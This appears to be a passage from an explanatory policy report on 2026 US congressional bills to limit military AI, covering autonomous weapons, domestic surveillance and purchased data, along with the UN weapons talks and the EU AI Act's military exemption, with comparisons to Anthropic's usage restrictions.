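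By mid-November, the new limits that members of Congress had proposed depended mainly on the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not finished. Congress passes such an act every year to set Pentagon policy, so members try to attach proposals that would probably fail on their own.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI between March and July. Nearly all the sponsors were Democrats. The table summarizes five bills, based on their sponsors' descriptions, their official titles or press reports.

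| Bill | Sponsors | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, March | Slotkin | Humans must authorise when and how lethal autonomous weapons fire | No AI spying on people in the United States without a legal reason |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), 2 June | Kirsten Gillibrand | No development of offensive fully autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance with AI |
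| HALO Act (S. 4697), 8 June | Adam Schiff | Design and safety requirements | Guardrails for surveillance systems that use AI |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (S. 4707), 8 June | Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Human oversight and manual override until systems are reliable enough | Less specific than the other Senate bills |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, 17 July | Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs | Human oversight or approval of lethal force; extra checks on AI-generated targets | None reported |

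Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to Anthropic's two restrictions, judging by her office's summary, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Its weapons ban is stricter in one respect, because it would stop the Pentagon from developing such weapons with anyone's software, whereas Anthropic only withholds Claude. The ban is limited to "offensive" weapons, so it would presumably still allow guns that defend ships against missiles. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day she introduced it.

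Responsible Statecraft reports that Slotkin's surveillance ban prohibits AI spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" only where there is no legal reason for it. In the earlier example, an agency profiles a whole city to find spies near a naval base. If government lawyers consider that programme lawful, the agency has a legal reason, and the ban adds little to an "any lawful use" clause.

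The bill from Coons and Reed reflects Dario Amodei's argument about reliability. It would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The limit would end once systems reached that threshold, which suits an objection to today's models. Its effect would depend largely on who sets the threshold and how closely the test resembles combat.

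Of the five proposals, only the one from Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs has a Republican sponsor, Barrett. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes its requirement that lethal uses be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches would probably comply. The proposal exempts missile defence.

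For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is a sensible precaution against a model's mistakes, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. An officer who checked that target against the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated record would have complied with the rule without catching the error. Requiring recent, independent evidence would address that problem better.

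### What the Senate committee adopted

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the authorisation act. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules largely follow the bill from Coons and Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. They also use much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Slotkin had expected her own proposal to be included and told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that being in the base text means the parties agree on a provision.

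The bill's central requirement is that the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that comes from Directive 3000.09 and is equally vague in both. The committee added Kelly's demand that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved the target, so neither phrase amounts to Anthropic's ban.

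The detailed conditions are stricter. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic it uses to choose targets.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers and the enemy jams its radio. Anthropic's restriction would not allow Claude to control the drone at all. Under the committee's text, the commander could claim to have exercised judgment at launch, but nobody could supervise or stop the drone after the jamming began. The Pentagon might answer that the drone has a fail-safe, such as returning home when it loses contact. If the drone keeps attacking instead, it seems not to meet the conditions, unless the Pentagon only has to show that operators could intervene while the link worked.

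The Senate bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). As described, the ban is broader than Anthropic's because it would protect foreigners in the country as well as citizens, and would apply even when an agency is watching only one person.

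Such a broad ban would stop military counterintelligence officers from using AI to follow a single suspected spy, so Congress is unlikely to enact it without exceptions, which will determine how much protection it gives. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's safeguards against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. If the final text exempts anything otherwise lawful, as Slotkin's bill reportedly does, the programme at the naval base could go ahead.

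The committee was firmest about nuclear weapons. It would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

### Checks, waivers and secret programmes

Anthropic could not check how the military used Claude Gov. The committee would give part of that job to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would test whether systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

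The bill would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Hegseth could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting his own directive, which Trump has ordered him to update. If Congress copies the current process, the waiver for urgent military need would presumably survive.

A statute that regulates the Pentagon generally covers its classified programmes unless Congress exempts them, and the Arms Control Association describes no such exemption. Inspectors and congressional staff with clearances could therefore ask for records that Anthropic was never allowed to see. But the committee wrote its rules for the military, so they would not stop the FBI from using the same model to profile residents.

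The Senate committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, and its bill provides for a robotics and autonomous systems command.

The House bill defers more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and AI and to consider many of the same issues, but would let the department decide most of them.

### Incident reports and retaliation

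Both chambers want the Pentagon to learn from AI failures. The Senate committee would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems across the department, from development to operation.

The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. The committee's bill has a section on a similar subject, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). This section may be a separate proposal, since "insider threat" refers to threats from a company's own staff, such as theft or sabotage.

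Suppliers' reports would be most useful for faults that appear in training and testing. Anthropic cannot report that Claude Gov misread an order on a classified network, because it cannot see the order or the answer. A supplier that runs its model in its own data centre, as OpenAI says it does, could report more.

Congress has done less about retaliation against suppliers. Coons and Reed's announcement of their bill referred to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that insisted on safeguards (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). But neither the Arms Control Association nor Bloomberg Law describes a provision in the committee's bill that would stop the Pentagon from doing this again.

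The bill has sections on related subjects, headed "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk" and "Ensuring competition in artificial intelligence procurement". The official record, U.S. Congress' *S. 4784* (2026), lists Section 3252 and Section 4713 among the laws the bill cites, but bills often cite a law without changing it.

Congress could reverse the effect of the D.C. Circuit's ruling by adding one sentence to Section 4713. The two judges in the majority were interpreting the section's phrase "otherwise manipulate." A sentence stating that a restriction is not manipulation if the supplier discloses it before the sale would make Judge Henderson's reading law, though the Pentagon could still refuse to buy the product.

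### The votes and the end of the session

The House committee approved its bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own a week later by 18 to 9. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran and the overall level of spending, according to MeriTalk. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, mostly along party lines.

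The Senate does not seem to have passed its own version since. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), dated 15 October, still compared the House's act with the Senate committee's draft. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on that committee, later predicted that Congress would settle the authorisation act and defence spending at the same time (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). A dispute over spending could therefore delay the AI rules.

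Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported on 17 November 2026 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. Bills not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce the stronger proposals. They have also promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting, which could include the treatment of Anthropic. But Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

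### Bills on purchased data

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act is the bill most relevant to purchased phone-location records, though it does not mention AI. It would bar law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records from data brokers when they would need a court order to demand the same records from a company. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, advocacy groups were still urging Congress to address purchased data.

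Under such a law, the analyst who wants to profile a city could not buy the year of location records, regardless of which model the agency used or what the supplier's contract allowed. Anthropic's restriction, by contrast, leaves the agency free to buy the data and give it to another company's model.

Opponents of the 2024 bill objected that it would deny American agencies data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That is a good argument for limiting what brokers may sell to anyone, but a weaker one for letting the government buy the records, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest the people it tracks.

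A ban on data purchases would not stop an agency from using a model to analyze public social-media posts or messages the agency had already collected under Section 702. To protect people from such analysis, Congress would have to regulate it as well as the purchases.

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

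The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

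In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start negotiating a binding one, and around 100 countries favoured adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for obstruction that week (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

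China's position is less clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted the law to cover only their use. Such a treaty would let it go on developing and stockpiling them. News reports on the 2026 conference name the United States and Russia as opponents of stronger language but do not include China's position.

Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. No single country could veto it, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, China and Russia have not joined either of the earlier treaties. It could still make the weapons less acceptable and harder to sell.

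If the United States ratified a ban, it would become part of the law that limits an "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon could then no longer use any supplier's model for the prohibited attacks, even if no contracts were renegotiated. The ban would not affect domestic surveillance, which the talks do not cover.

### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law in force in any large market, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies. EU countries remain responsible for their own national security, so each can set its own limits.

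The EU AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, so a European defence ministry could use an AI system to select targets without meeting the Act's requirements, though the law of war would still apply. If a police force used the same system in ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would cover that use. A spy agency's surveillance is also exempt if its purpose is national security, and governments have a good deal of room to decide what counts as national security.

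### What a statute can do that a contract cannot

A statute can bind every supplier at once. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from signing with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but a law against profiling residents in bulk would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used. It would also cover a model the military trained itself or downloaded for free, which may have no supplier to impose a usage policy.

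Statutory restrictions are more durable than contractual ones because Congress has to vote to repeal them, while the two parties to a contract can delete a restriction in private. Presidential rules are also less durable than statutes. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with NSPM-11. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in Trump's directives of June 2026, but Trump or his successor could reverse it without congressional approval.

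Congress can also enforce its rules in ways a company cannot. It can withhold money from a programme, demand classified records and let people sue when an agency surveils them illegally. These powers do little good if members do not use them, and secrecy would still make violations hard to discover.

The main weakness of statutes is that they are slow to pass. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their surveillance clause three days after critics found a gap in it, while Congress spent months without finishing a bill it passes every year. Legislators also have to define what they are regulating. If they ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human, the military could avoid the ban by having an officer approve a target from a model's list every ten seconds, though such hurried approval may prevent few mistakes.

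Congress can reduce this problem by writing rules that change with the technology, like the reliability threshold in the bill from Coons and Reed, and by revising them in the annual authorisation act. A developer can still react faster when it finds a fault in its own model. If Anthropic discovered in testing that Claude confused ambulances with troop carriers, it could warn the Pentagon and restrict that use in its next contract long before Congress held a hearing.

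Congress could also legislate against Anthropic's position, either by authorising the surveillance the company fears or by requiring every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use" as a condition of selling to the military. Under that requirement, only companies willing to give up the Pentagon's business could keep contractual restrictions like Anthropic's.
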